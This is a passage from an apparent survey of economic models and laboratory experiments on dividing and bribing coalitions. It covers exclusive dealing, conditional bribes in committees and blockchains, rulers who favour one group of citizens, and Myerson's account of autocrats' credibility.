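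This goes against the intuition that a scattered opposition is hard to buy off because there are so many people to pay. In the lawsuits that Spier and Che studied, the plaintiffs also do worse when the settlement offers come one after another.

Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, makes a related argument about blockchains, which are shared records of transactions. In many blockchains, participants called miners compete to extend the record by contributing computing power, and anyone who controls most of that power can rewrite the record. An earlier analysis had used the miners' expected losses from an attack as a bound on the cost of bribing them. Newman shows that this bound is loose, because a small miner hardly affects whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the damage if it does, so she may take part for a smaller bribe. The same weakness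 exists even if the attacker doesn't approach the miners one at a time.

### Members who can't be bypassed

The calculation assumes that members are interchangeable, so the party can always go to someone else. But a veto member is pivotal at every stage, so the party still has to pay her in full. Chen and Zápal found that the presence of a veto member can reverse the effect of making offers one at a time.

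Suppose one buyer has size 1 and the other size 2. Under monopoly pricing, each buyer loses 14 per unit of size and the incumbent gains 10. To keep the rival out, the incumbent must sign buyers with a total size of at least 2. If it makes both offers at once, it pays the large buyer 28, collects 30 and shuts out the rival. If it makes them in turn, it first asks the small buyer to sign for no payment. She signs because she knows that if she refuses, the incumbent will still find it worthwhile to pay the large buyer, and she will face the monopoly price anyway. The incumbent now gains 10 from her even if the rival enters. Signing the large buyer would cost 28 and bring in only 20 more, so the incumbent doesn't sign him and the rival enters.

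The large buyer's veto thus saves the coalition but doesn't protect the small buyer, who loses 14 without compensation. Everyone else is at least as well off as under simultaneous offers. Chen and Zápal prove that the rival always enters under sequential offers when the veto buyers' signatures are enough on their own to keep it out. When they aren't enough, the incumbent may still exclude the rival. For example, with buyers of sizes 1, 1 and 3 and a threshold of 4, it can pay the large buyer 42, sign up a small one for nothing, and keep 8.

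If the threshold is 3 instead, the incumbent's best plan is to offer the first small buyer nothing and expect her to refuse. Once she does, the second small buyer knows that if he also refuses, the incumbent will pay the large buyer and exclude the rival, so he signs for nothing. The incumbent then earns 10 from him and lets the rival in, which is better than the 8 it would earn by excluding the rival. Chen and Zápal suggest that this strategy could explain why firms sometimes make exclusive offers that buyers reject, as some retailers rejected offers from Norway's postal service.

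When offers are made one at a time and no buyer has a veto, even the largest buyer can end up with nothing. In the earlier example with buyers of sizes 1, 1 and 1.5 and a threshold of 1.5, an incumbent making simultaneous offers paid the largest buyer 21. If the incumbent approaches her first, she gets nothing, because she knows that if she refused, it could pay the two small buyers 28 for a gain of 35.

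### What free exclusion takes for granted

For the order of offers to matter, the members have to see what has happened before their turn. Rasmusen and colleagues point out that if each buyer decides without knowing her place in the order or what the others did, the game is the same as one with simultaneous offers.

They also have to reason backwards correctly and trust one another to do so. The first of the 100 buyers signs without being paid only because she has worked out what the party would do after refusals that never happen, and how later buyers would respond. If she thinks some of those buyers will refuse out of principle or confusion, she might decide that her own refusal could matter. She also has to know the party's gain fairly precisely. In the ten-member coalition that needs nine defections, the party succeeds if it gains 10 per member, but if it gains only 9, it would have to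 pay eight members a total of 112, which is more than its total gain of 90. Experiments can test how well people reason this way.

The offers must also be final. Rasmusen and colleagues concede that the party needs all the bargaining power here. A pivotal member who could name her own price might demand the whole monopoly profit instead of settling for 14. Acceptances must be final too, because a payment commits the party to continuing only if the member who took it can't return the money.

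### Paying only for decisive votes

A party that can't make its offers one at a time may get a similar discount by attaching conditions to them. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost if she can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

The illustration in Dal Bó's working paper of the same title (2004) involves three neighbours who own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it, and the sale goes through if at least two of them vote for it. Suppose each would lose 14. Before the vote, the developer makes all three the same promise: 1 for voting yes, plus 14 more if that vote turns out to be decisive. One neighbour then faces these results:

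| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 15 − 14 = 1 |
| Both yes | −14 | 1 − 14 = −13 |

In the top row the sale fails however she votes, and in the bottom row it succeeds however she votes, so in both she might as well take the 1. Her vote matters only in the middle row, where the developer covers her loss. Voting yes leaves her better off by 1 in every row, and the same is true for the other two neighbours. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays 3 in total for a decision that costs the neighbours 42.

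If she could pay only for the yes vote itself, she would have to give two neighbours slightly more than 14 each, about 28 in total, to be sure of winning. The total would be the same if her promise to pay depended on the sale going through.

Talking to each other doesn't help the neighbours, because each would gain 1 by breaking an agreement to vote no. Unlike selective payments, the trick also works when offers are secret, since voting yes is best for each neighbour whatever the others have been promised.

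The same promise works on the ten-member coalition, where a defector loses 14 even if the others hold out. The dominant party can offer each member 15 if no more than five others defect, and 1 otherwise. All ten accept, so it pays 10 in total. The first section's offer of 1 to each member also cost 10, but the members could defeat it by agreeing to refuse. They can't defeat this one, because the larger payment insures each of them against being the one whose defection mattered.

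Dal Bó finds that the result holds for committees of any size and under any voting rule short of unanimity, however little the outsider gains and however much the members lose. He offers it as a possible explanation for why interest groups seem to get favours worth far more than they spend on politicians. Most of the working paper, though, is about why real committees aren't this easy to capture:

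- **Unanimity.** If all three neighbours must agree, each yes vote is decisive and each costs 14. The drawback is that any member of an ordinary committee could then block proposals that nearly everyone else wants.
- **Secret ballots.** If the developer can't see individual votes, she can't tell whose was decisive, and the price goes back up to about 28.
- **Personal costs of voting yes.** A legislator may lose her seat for supporting a bad project, even if her vote changed nothing. If this costs each member 5, the developer has to pay all three at least that much, or 15. Once the cost exceeds 28, she does better to compensate two members in full for both of their losses.
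- **Enforceable agreements.** Members who can sign contracts to fine anyone who votes yes can raise the price as high as they like. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties partly serve this purpose.

A secret ballot hides votes from constituents as well as from the briber, so it also weakens personal accountability. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless pressure from constituents is strong and well informed. This fits the common practice of using secret ballots in general elections, where voters answer to nobody, and public votes in legislatures.

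He also considers letting a committee hear the offers and then vote in secret on whether to switch to unanimity. If any one member can force the switch, the outsider has to compensate everybody, so she buys the decision only when she gains more from it than they lose. If the switch itself requires a unanimous vote, she can block it by compensating a single member.

### The P + epsilon attack

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes much the same trick in cryptocurrency and credits it to Andrew Miller. The trick's original target was SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which users vote on whether a fact is true and everyone who votes with the majority gets a reward, P. The designers hoped people would vote honestly because they expected others to.

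Suppose the claim is false and the reward is 10. An attacker promises 11 to anyone who votes "true", but only if the majority votes "false". A user who expects the others to vote "false" earns 11 by voting "true" and only 10 by voting "false". If she expects them to vote "true", she earns 10 by voting "true" and nothing by voting "false". So everyone votes "true", the condition for payment is never met, and the attacker gets the result without paying anything. Users don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the attacker compensates them if it fails.

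Buterin argues that Bitcoin-style mining has the same weakness. Miners earned 25 bitcoins for extending whichever version of the record won, so an attacker could promise to pay them 25.01 for extending a fraudulent version if that version lost. He imagines the fraud hitting many victims at once, so that none has a strong enough reason to fight it alone.

In a discussion that DanielVarga (2015) opened with *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, a commenter doubted that voting with the attacker was a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. The doubt has some merit. Suppose 51 of 101 users vote "false" and 50 vote "true". The 51 get 10 each, and the 50 get 11 each from the attacker, who has lost the vote and owes 550. If one of the 51 switches sides, "true" wins and she still gets 10, so nobody gains by switching. But this balance is hard to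 reach and easy to upset. Each of the 51 would rather be one of the 50, and anyone who isn't sure that her vote is decisive does better by voting "true". Buterin considered having users aim for such a split by voting at random with agreed odds, but rejected the idea because each user would then prefer to vote with the attacker every time. Dal Bó's version prevents this balance by paying the decisive voter more than she loses.

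Even if a successful attack costs the attacker nothing, its promise to pay must be believable. The attacker needs enough money to pay if the attack fails, and a way to commit to paying, such as a trusted escrow service or a self-executing contract. Defenders can raise the amount it has to put up. Buterin describes a scheme in which users pay a large deposit, and those in the minority lose more of it when the vote is closer. The attack still works in principle, but the promised bribe must exceed the deposit rather than just one round's reward. He also admits that mining had survived despite being vulnerable to this attack, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that an attacker can't be sure of winning.

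*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) compares bribes that participants earn by following instructions with bribes that they earn only if the attack succeeds. In Dal Bó's model, the second kind doesn't reduce the briber's costs, although it sounds safer. The briber saves money by promising to pay only if the bribe is decisive or only if the attack fails, because the promise itself makes those events unlikely.

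### How general the results are

Sequential offers and conditional payments both rely on members becoming more willing to accept when others accept. In the 2003 paper on coordination and discrimination, Segal shows that under this condition, a rule against either steering people or discriminating between them reduces the number of deals the contracting party makes. Such rules have little or no effect where people become less willing to accept as others do. A group like that, such as one whose last few holdouts can expect the best terms, is not much exposed to divide-and-rule offers anyway.

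Genicot and Ray assume conditions that favor coordination among the members as much as possible, and find that the members still lose. If the contracting party can approach each person only once, it makes good offers to a first group simultaneously, then approaches the rest in turn on terms close to the worst that any of them could face. This resembles Segal and Whinston's sequence, in which full payments are followed by free signatures, even though there is no sharp threshold here. If the party can return to people who have refused, there are many equilibria. The members can hold it off for a while in some of them, but can't do so forever in any.

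When the party can make each deal depend on what everyone else does, it may not want to break the coalition. Segal's 1999 paper finds that such a party brings about the outcome with the greatest total wealth, while threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. In the ten-member example, total wealth is greatest if the coalition survives, because its failure destroys 40. The party could threaten each member that if she doesn't pay, the other nine will defect, as their contracts require. She would pay up to 14 to prevent this, so the party could collect almost 140 from the group, compared with the 100 it would gain by breaking the coalition. Dal Bó rules this out by assuming that the outsider can pay the voters but can't charge them.

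## Weingast's model: a ruler who shares the spoils with one group

Unlike the outsider in Dal Bó's model, a ruler can take from people as well as pay them, so he can rob one group and use part of the proceeds to keep another quiet. Weingast (1997) modelled this in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* to explain why officials ever respect citizens' rights. He argues that limits on a government have to be self-enforcing. Officials keep to them only when it is in their interest, which usually means when they expect citizens to act together against a violation.

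### The game

A ruler faces two groups of citizens, A and B, and needs the support of at least one of them to stay in power. He moves first and can rob both groups, one group or neither. (Weingast's word is "transgress", which covers any violation of rights, of which robbery is the simplest case.) Both groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. A group loses something by challenging him, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups take part. In the notation used for the ten-member coalition, N is 2 and N* is 1, because one defection is enough to save the ruler.

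In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) assign numerical payoffs to a version of the game. A group that is robbed loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3 because the robbery destroys half of what he takes. If he robs only one group, he gives 1 of the 3 to the other group. The table shows gains and losses relative to the outcome in which the ruler robs nobody, assuming that a group loses 1 by challenging him, whether or not the challenge succeeds.

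| Ruler's move | Who challenges | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robs both | Nobody | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Robs both | A only | +6 | −7 | −6 |
| Robs both | A and B | Fails | −1 | −1 |
| Robs A, pays B | Nobody | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Robs A, pays B | A only | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Robs A, pays B | B only | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| Robs A, pays B | A and B | Fails | −1 | −1 |

If the ruler robs both groups, they have a coordination problem. Each group should challenge the ruler if it expects the other to, and otherwise do nothing. Joining the other's challenge cuts a group's loss from 6 to 1, while challenging alone adds 1 to its loss. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The groups could solve the problem by talking, since neither would want to break an agreement to challenge.

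If the ruler shares with B, an agreement no longer helps. B gets 1 by doing nothing, 0 by challenging alone and −1 by challenging with A, so B does best by doing nothing, regardless of what A does. A can see this, so it doesn't challenge either. B might promise to help, but A would have no reason to believe it.

When the game is played only once and both groups are selfish, it has three equilibria in which no one randomizes. The ruler robs both groups, only A, or only B, but never leaves both alone. If the groups are good at coordinating, he can't get away with robbing both, so he robs one and shares the proceeds with the other. That reduces his gain from 6 to 2 and the groups' combined loss from 12 to 5, but the victim loses as much as before.

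If B is selfish and the game lasts a single round, the ruler only has to leave B alone and doesn't need to pay it 1. If the ruler robbed A and gave B nothing, B would still stand aside, because it would lose 1 by challenging the ruler and gain nothing. The payment matters when B has another reason to resist, such as disgust at the robbery or fear that the ruler will rob B next.

### Repeated play and limits agreed in advance

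Weingast's remedy relies on that fear. If the ruler and the groups face each other year after year, each group can make its help depend on how the other has behaved. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy, because one failure to help sets off a lasting change in behaviour.

Suppose both groups plan to challenge any robbery of either one. If either group ever fails to, they stop helping each other for good and the ruler robs both of them every year. If the ruler robs A and B stands aside, B gains 1 this year instead of losing 1 by resisting, so it is 2 better off. But it then loses 6 in every later year. B therefore does better to resist unless a loss next year matters to it less than a quarter as much as the same loss today. The ruler expects both groups to challenge him, so he robs nobody and neither group has to fight.

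Repeated play also allows much worse outcomes. If B expects the ruler to keep robbing A and paying B forever, B earns 1 every year by standing aside and has no selfish reason to resist. Repetition makes mutual defence possible, but the groups still need some way to settle on it.

This is difficult because one group has just lost something and the other hasn't, and they may sincerely disagree about whether the ruler did anything wrong. Weingast argues that citizens are unlikely to resolve such differences without a central device, such as a constitution or a pact between the leaders of rival groups. The constitution or pact states in advance which acts both sides will treat as violations. It needs no outside enforcer, because the ruler obeys it for fear of what the two groups would do together. Such a pact lasts only if each side prefers keeping it to breaking it and will defend the other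 side's rights as well as its own.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend this reasoning to law in general. They try to explain legal order without assuming either a government that can already punish people or citizens who are naturally inclined to obey. In their account, ordinary people punish offenders, for instance by refusing to deal with them. This requires a shared scheme for deciding what is punishable and an institution that can spell the scheme out. Hadfield and Weingast find that the institution can do this only if it has qualities such as openness, clarity and stability.

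Clear limits matter because vague ones let the ruler present the robbery of A as an ordinary tax or a fair punishment, and let B accept its share without admitting that it has broken the pact. Even a clear text won't restrain the ruler if nobody expects anyone else to act on it. Hadfield and Weingast therefore describe the rule of law as a kind of equilibrium made up of beliefs and behaviour as well as institutions, and note that two decades of efforts to build it in poor countries have largely failed.

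### England in 1688

Weingast's main historical example is the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, in which the English replaced James II with William of Orange and his wife Mary. The two groups are the political parties of the time, the Whigs and the Tories. Around 1680 the Whigs tried to bar James, a Catholic, from inheriting the throne, and the Tories sided with the Crown. Charles II then used his control over town charters to drive Whigs out of local government and weaken them in parliamentary elections. The Tories benefited and mostly went along with this, like the favored group in the model.

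James became king in 1685 and soon turned on the Tories too. He removed many of them from office and challenged the privileges of the Church of England, to which they were devoted. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited William to intervene, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed acts that a king could not lawfully commit, including suspending laws and raising taxes without Parliament's consent. In Weingast's interpretation, the settlement gave the two parties agreed limits that they would both defend.

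The events before the settlement support Weingast's account of the problem better than his remedy. The Tories did not defend the Whigs while the Whigs were the only victims, and joined them only after James had made victims of the Tories too, which is when resistance is possible in the model. William also brought an army, so the two parties did not have to defeat the king alone.

*The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) attributes the revolution to the rise of commercial farming, rather than to clever institutional design that solved a coordination problem between rival elites. Commercial farming had produced landowners whose income did not depend on royal favour. They wanted equal rights under the law, open markets and the freedom to form broad coalitions against people who lived off such favour. The evidence is from an earlier conflict, and covers who sided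 with the Crown and who with Parliament at the start of the English Civil War. This explanation has a different emphasis from Weingast's game but is compatible with it, because a ruler has less to offer a group that doesn't need his favours and so will find it harder to make that group a beneficiary.

Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, uses data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament to trace how elite coalitions formed and broke apart. He concludes that the revolution and the settlement after 1702 did less to secure property rights than to establish a solid coalition of elites, who by then held fairly settled views on the issues that had repeatedly divided them. Weingast's remedy needs such a coalition, but if the elites already agreed, the constitutional documents may have recorded their agreement more than they created it.

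### Repetition also helps the ruler

Trigger strategies let each group punish the other for failing to help. Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can use the same method to punish a group for helping. They call repetition a "two-edged sword" because the ruler, too, can choose his next victim based on what happened last year.

In one example, the ruler robs A in the first period and shares the spoils with B. If B does nothing, he continues to do so. If B challenges him, he robs B in the next period and offers A the share. He stops robbing only if A, now the beneficiary, also challenges him, so that he has faced successful joint resistance twice in a row.

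A selfish B won't resist a ruler who behaves like this. It gets 1 in every period by standing aside. If it resists, it loses 1 now and at least 1 more in the next period, and after that it can hope at best for a peace worth 0.

Cason and Mui therefore also consider groups with social preferences, which care about more than their own payoff. Such a group dislikes what the ruler gains from robbery and would rather he robbed nobody, even if it lost its share. It still has to worry whether the other group feels the same way. If A is selfish, it will take the ruler's money once B becomes the victim, and B will remain the victim from then on.

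The risk can be large. Suppose B dislikes the ruler's gains so much that each period of robbery feels like an additional loss of 3, and that each period counts for nine tenths as much as the one before. Being the beneficiary forever is worth 1 − 3, or −2, per period, or −20 in total. If B resists and A later helps B in return, B loses only about 2. But if A doesn't, B becomes the permanent victim and loses about 83. Even if B is sure that A will join the first challenge, it should resist only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that A will help it later.

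A beneficiary who hates the robbery may therefore do nothing, and the victim can't tell her from one who is happy to take the money. Cason and Mui show that communication can help here, although it would be useless if everyone were known to be selfish. In the equilibrium they describe, a beneficiary with social preferences says she intends to challenge, and a selfish one says she doesn't. The victim challenges only after hearing that the beneficiary will. A selfish beneficiary gains nothing in that round by lying, because the victim would then challenge alone and fail.

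The ruler also has to know who resisted in order to punish them. If he can see that a beneficiary turned against him but not which one, he can't single that group out next time. Secret ballots similarly protect committee members from bribery in Dal Bó's model. Cason and Mui tested this idea, along with the effects of repetition and communication, on human subjects.

### More than two groups

A ruler who faces several groups can vary his terms more finely. In *A Theory of Political Favoritism and Internal Conflicts*, Camboni and Porcellacchia (2020) model a government that publicly demands a tax from each group. The groups then decide in turn whether to comply or resist. Resistance is more likely to succeed when the resisting groups have more military power between them, so one group's decision to resist can encourage others.

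The government's best plan is to rank the groups. It taxes its favourite so lightly that the favourite wouldn't resist even if all the others did. The second group knows the favourite won't join a revolt, so the government can tax the second group more heavily. The government can tax each lower group more still, because that group would have fewer allies, down to the bottom group, which would have to fight alone.

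A simplified example shows how much more the government can raise by ranking the groups. Suppose three groups and the government each hold a quarter of the military power, the chance that a revolt succeeds equals the share of power behind it, and resisting costs a group 3. A tax of 4 on every group is safe and raises 12. Even if all three revolted, each would have a three-quarters chance of saving 4, which is worth only the 3 that resisting costs. If the government instead charges the favourite 4, the second group 6 and the third group 12, it raises 22 and still nobody gains by resisting. The second group could count only on the third, so it would have a half chance of saving 6, while the third, resisting alone, would have a quarter chance of saving 12.

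This closely resembles Chan's ranking scheme, but the favoured groups are different. An incumbent seeking signatures generally pays whichever group of buyers will sign for the least. In Camboni and Porcellacchia's main version, the government favours the groups with the most military power relative to their wealth. Richer groups pay lower rates if they also tend to have a higher ratio of military power to wealth.

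Camboni and Porcellacchia find the same strategy in France in 1465, when a coalition of great nobles besieged the king in Paris. The nobles had sworn to support one another's demands, but the king negotiated with each separately. He gave the strongest noble everything he had demanded for himself. That noble then pressed for peace, so the king could give the next strongest somewhat less, and the rest even less.

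The ranking also gives groups a reason to fight each other, since a group that overtakes a rival pays less. The fighting can suit the ruler in the short run, but it makes the country less stable. Groups that are likely enough to support one another can escape the ranking, because the government does better by bargaining with them as a bloc. They get better terms, partly at the expense of the groups they leave out.

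### A bribe that the ruler never has to pay

In the games above, the ruler shares his takings whether or not anyone threatens him. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, describe a ruler who exploits every group and normally keeps all the takings. He can be removed only if one group proposes it and another agrees. If a group proposes removing him, he taxes that group at a punishing rate and gives the proceeds to the group whose agreement it needs. Every group foresees this, so none proposes his removal and he doesn't have to pay anyone.

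Cason and Mui's numbers can illustrate the idea if the groups move one after the other. Suppose the ruler intends to rob both groups, and A moves first and openly challenges him. If the ruler made no offer, B would join the challenge, because losing 1 is better than losing 6. But suppose that before B decides, he can promise to leave it alone and give it 1 of the 3 he takes from A. B now gains 1 by standing aside and loses 1 by joining, so it stands aside and A loses 7. A foresees this, so it accepts the loss of 6 and doesn't challenge him. The ruler robs both groups and keeps the full 6, because he never has to pay B.

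A ruler who had to share from the start would keep only 2. He does better by holding back the offer until someone resists, as long as he can then make it quickly enough. The unused offer works much like Dal Bó's conditional bribes. A ruler may therefore be dividing his opponents even when he pays no bribes.

The ruler does need to be able to pay if someone challenges him. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier therefore argue that such regimes are more likely where foreign aid or natural resources give the ruler money to buy off opponents, and where the groups are short-sighted, since removing the ruler requires sacrifices now and brings benefits later. Their example, as Cason and Mui recount, is Mobutu, who ruled Zaire.

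### Why supporters might not believe the ruler

All of these offers depend on the beneficiary trusting the ruler. Once the danger has passed, the ruler may no longer need the group that saved him, and no court above him can make him keep his promise. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, examines how this affects a leader's ability to recruit supporters.

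In Myerson's model, a ruler collects an income from an island and must defeat challengers who arrive at random. He relies on captains, who bring troops to each battle in return for a promised income afterwards. If he could cheat them without consequence, no captain would believe him and he would have no army. Myerson therefore looks at a milder kind of absolute ruler, who deals with each captain separately. A captain who isn't paid will desert, but the others won't find out.

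The smallest income for which a captain will fight is

c × (δ + λ) / p,

where c is what a battle costs him, δ is the rate at which he discounts the future, λ is the average number of challengers per year and p is his side's chance of winning. Suppose a battle costs each captain 10, the discount rate is 5 per cent, and a challenger arrives every five years on average, so that λ is 0.2. If each side has 75 captains, p is one half and each captain needs 5 a year.

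Suppose also that the island yields 1,000 a year. If the ruler pays all 75 captains, his position is worth about 4,167 to him, counting future income and the risk of defeat. If he quietly stops paying 13 of them, he saves 65 a year, but his chance of winning the next battle falls from 50 to about 43 per cent. (This assumes an exponent of 1.5 for how strongly numbers affect a battle, one of the values Myerson considers most interesting.) His position is now worth about 4,203, so he gains by cheating. The captains can work this out too, so they won't believe that he intends to keep all 75.

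Myerson's solution is a court or council where the supporters meet and can judge the ruler together. If he cheats one captain, they all hear about it, stop trusting him and refuse to fight. Even a courtier's unexplained absence can alert the others. In the example, a ruler whose captains have all deserted collects the full 1,000 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 4,000 to him. That is less than the 4,167 he gets by paying everyone, so he keeps his word. Giving his supporters the power to bring him down makes him better off, because without it he could not recruit as many as he wants.

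The court protects only the ruler's supporters. Myerson describes the basic social contract as one between a leader and the people who actively help him win power, and these people may be content for him to rob everyone else. But to make his promises to them believable, the ruler has to let them act together. The court is therefore also a group of powerful people who can coordinate against him, which divide-and-rule is supposed to prevent.

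Weingast's beneficiary has no such court. If the ruler cheats B, the only other group that could help B punish him is A, which B has just allowed him to rob. This gives B a selfish reason to defend A, or at least to ask for its share in advance. (An AI that nobody could hold to its promises would have similar trouble recruiting people.)

### How the ruler's game differs from exclusive dealing

The incumbent seller and the ruler both succeed by favouring some members and leaving the losses with the rest. A pivotal buyer needs 14 just to break even, but the ruler's beneficiary gives up nothing by standing aside, so the ruler can win its support with a payment of 1 or even nothing. The beneficiary also ends up better off than it would have been without the robbery, so it has a reason to keep the ruler in power.

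The ruler also funds his bribe differently from the incumbent. The incumbent pays bonuses first and recovers the money later through high prices, much of it from buyers who received no bonus. It needs enough money to cover the bonuses until then, and it loses that money if too few buyers sign. The ruler takes money from the victim and passes some of it to the favoured group, so he needs no funds of his own. But if he waits until someone challenges him before making an offer, he needs reserves or an opponent with enough wealth to seize.

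In the basic antitrust model, the buyers decide once, the contracts bind them, and a court will normally make the incumbent pay what it promised. The ruler's deals aren't binding on anyone, so he has to keep his beneficiary's support every year, and the groups have another chance each year to combine against him.

Retaliation, too, is possible only in the ruler's game. An unpaid buyer cannot hurt the buyers who signed, and a buyer who refuses to sign loses only the payment. The ruler's victim, however, can refuse to help the beneficiary later, and the ruler can make a disloyal beneficiary his next victim. For the same reason, a rule against discrimination is harder to apply to a ruler than to a firm. Innes and Sexton could propose banning price discrimination because courts have power over the incumbent. A constitution that requires the ruler to treat all groups alike works only if the favoured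 group helps enforce it.

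## Laboratory experiments on bribed coalitions

The models in the earlier sections mostly assume that people accept any offer that leaves them slightly better off, reason backwards without mistakes and trust everyone else to do the same. Economists have tested these assumptions by having volunteers, mostly students, play the games for real money. Most of the experiments use groups of three, with one payer and a coalition of two, and the payer succeeds unless both members hold out. The instructions present the roles and payoff tables in neutral language, without mentioning monopolists or tyrants.

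### Uniform and selective offers

In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011) tested the exclusive-dealing model on 198 students in Copenhagen, who earned about €19 each for 90 minutes. Each group had one seller and two buyers. Subjects kept their roles for twenty rounds, and the computer regrouped them at random after each one. If both buyers refused to sign, they got 500 points each and the seller got 50. If at least one signed, each buyer got 165 points plus any payment she had accepted, and the seller got 500 minus what he paid. No subject played the rival, and the payoffs were set as if it always entered when both buyers refused. Each buyer therefore lost 335 points (x*) from exclusion and the seller gained 450 before payments, so he could afford to compensate one buyer in full but not both.

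Different subjects played each of the four versions of the game. The costs in the table are the seller's total payments in rounds where he kept the rival out.

| How the seller made his offers | Predicted exclusion | Actual exclusion | Predicted cost | Actual average cost | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both buyers | 0–100% | 53% | 0–450 | 286 | 143 |
| Different offers, both at once | 100% | 59% | 0–336 | 254 | 166 |
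| One at a time, first offer public | 100% | 81% | 0–1 | 248 | 214 |
| One at a time, first offer secret | 100% | 74% | 0–1 | 261 | 194 |

When sellers made both offers at once, letting them discriminate between buyers raised the exclusion rate only from 53 to 59 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Boone and colleagues note that Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, had already found no increase among buyers who couldn't talk to each other.

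Uniform offers did well partly because a single signature was enough. Buyers refused 65 per cent of them, but if each buyer refuses about two times in three, both refuse less than half the time. Refusing was also risky. The average uniform offer was 194 points, so refusing was the better choice for a buyer only if she thought the other was more than 58 per cent likely to refuse (194 divided by 335). Buyers who received offers in this range refused 64 per cent of the time, so refusing was better by a small margin, and a buyer who slightly underestimated the other's chance of refusing would have signed.

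Few sellers used selective offers in the way the theory suggests. Only 27 per cent of the pairs of offers gave one buyer more than 335 points and the other almost nothing. These pairs earned sellers an average of 119 points, compared with 183 for all other pairs and 208 for pairs in which both offers were moderate (roughly 36 to 235 points). Moderate offers work because each buyer fears that the other will sign, and when buyers couldn't talk, exploiting this fear earned sellers more than making one buyer a large offer.

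When the seller made both offers at once, buyers also refused 29 per cent of those above 335 points, even though these offers more than covered their loss.

The number of buyers seems to matter less than the share of them who must sign. Landeo (2012), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, a survey of this research, describes an experiment by Smith (2011) that varied both, using only uniform offers. Adding buyers had no significant effect, but exclusion became rarer when the seller needed a larger share of them. The basic theory doesn't predict this, since under a uniform offer exclusion can succeed or fail whatever share is required. The result makes sense if buyers are unsure of one another, because the seller then needs more of them to sign for fear that others will. Smith's result doesn't contradict the finding that many small buyers are cheaper to exclude than a few large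 ones, because that finding concerns offers made one at a time.

### When buyers can talk

Landeo and Spier let some pairs of buyers exchange non-binding messages about whether they intended to sign. Under uniform offers, this communication reduced exclusion and led sellers to offer more. Smith also found less exclusion when buyers could communicate.

Landeo and Spier report that sellers who could discriminate between buyers made divide-and-conquer offers more often when the buyers could communicate. As a result, exclusion among buyers who could communicate was more common under selective offers than under uniform ones, as Segal and Whinston's theory predicts.

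The experiment compared discriminatory offers with uniform ones and let buyers talk in both cases, so it does not show that talk harms buyers when the seller can discriminate. Boone and colleagues attribute the gap to how well buyers who could talk coordinated against uniform offers, and they describe such buyers as reasonably successful at refusing together.

Landeo and Spier's follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012), added a fourth person who played the rival and earned money only if both buyers refused. This person couldn't bid for the buyers, but in some sessions could send them free-text messages before they decided. The messages helped the buyers refuse together, and Landeo reports that sellers responded with more generous offers. An outsider who can send messages but can't bid can therefore help a coalition hold, at least when it has only two members.

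In both experiments, buyers signed more often when a human seller, rather than a computer, had chosen the terms. Landeo suggests that a human seller can make buyers think about fairness and feel inclined to return a favour if the offer seems decent. *Exclusive dealing and market foreclosure: further experimental results: comment* (2012), which responds to the follow-up, adds that buyers know their choice affects the seller's income and also want to avoid being the only one to refuse. Buyers' concern for other people can therefore help a briber as well as hinder him.

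The evidence on secret offers is less clear. Landeo and Spier found that secrecy made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably. Boone and colleagues had the seller make both offers secretly and at the same time. Exclusion was about as common as in their other versions with simultaneous offers, but the seller paid less for it than under uniform offers. The lower payments fit Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's prediction that secrecy can leave buyers without compensation and still keep the rival out.

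### Offers made one at a time

In theory, a seller who approaches the two buyers in turn should always succeed by paying 0 or 1 point, because the first buyer knows that the seller can buy off the second instead.

Approaching buyers in turn made exclusion more common, raising it to 81 per cent when the second buyer could see the first offer and 74 per cent when she couldn't. But exclusion still cost the seller about 250 points on average, roughly three quarters of one buyer's full loss. First buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less, and sellers offered them an average of 182 points when the offer was public and 186 when it was secret.

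Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject small shares in that game, and proposers learn to offer more. Boone and colleagues also show that if the seller and each buyer split the gains from every deal evenly, the first buyer would get about 196 points, close to what sellers actually offered. Under the same rule, the second buyer would get about 393 points if the first refused, far more than sellers offered.

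Expected earnings can explain the first buyers' refusals without any appeal to pride, because refusing often brought the rival in. After a first refusal, the second buyer signed only 51 per cent of the time in the public version and 43 per cent in the secret one. A first buyer who refused therefore had about an even chance of bringing the rival in, which was worth 335 points to her. On average, refusing was worth about 164 points in the public version and 191 in the secret one, close to the sellers' typical offers. The first buyers' expectations were about right for the actual participants, though wrong for a perfectly rational seller and second buyer.

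Both the sellers and the second buyers contributed to this. After a refusal, more than a third of sellers offered the second buyer 335 points or less, too little to make signing the better choice for her. Boone and colleagues suggest these sellers may have been taking a chance on a low offer. When sellers offered more than 335, second buyers still refused between a quarter and a third of the time.

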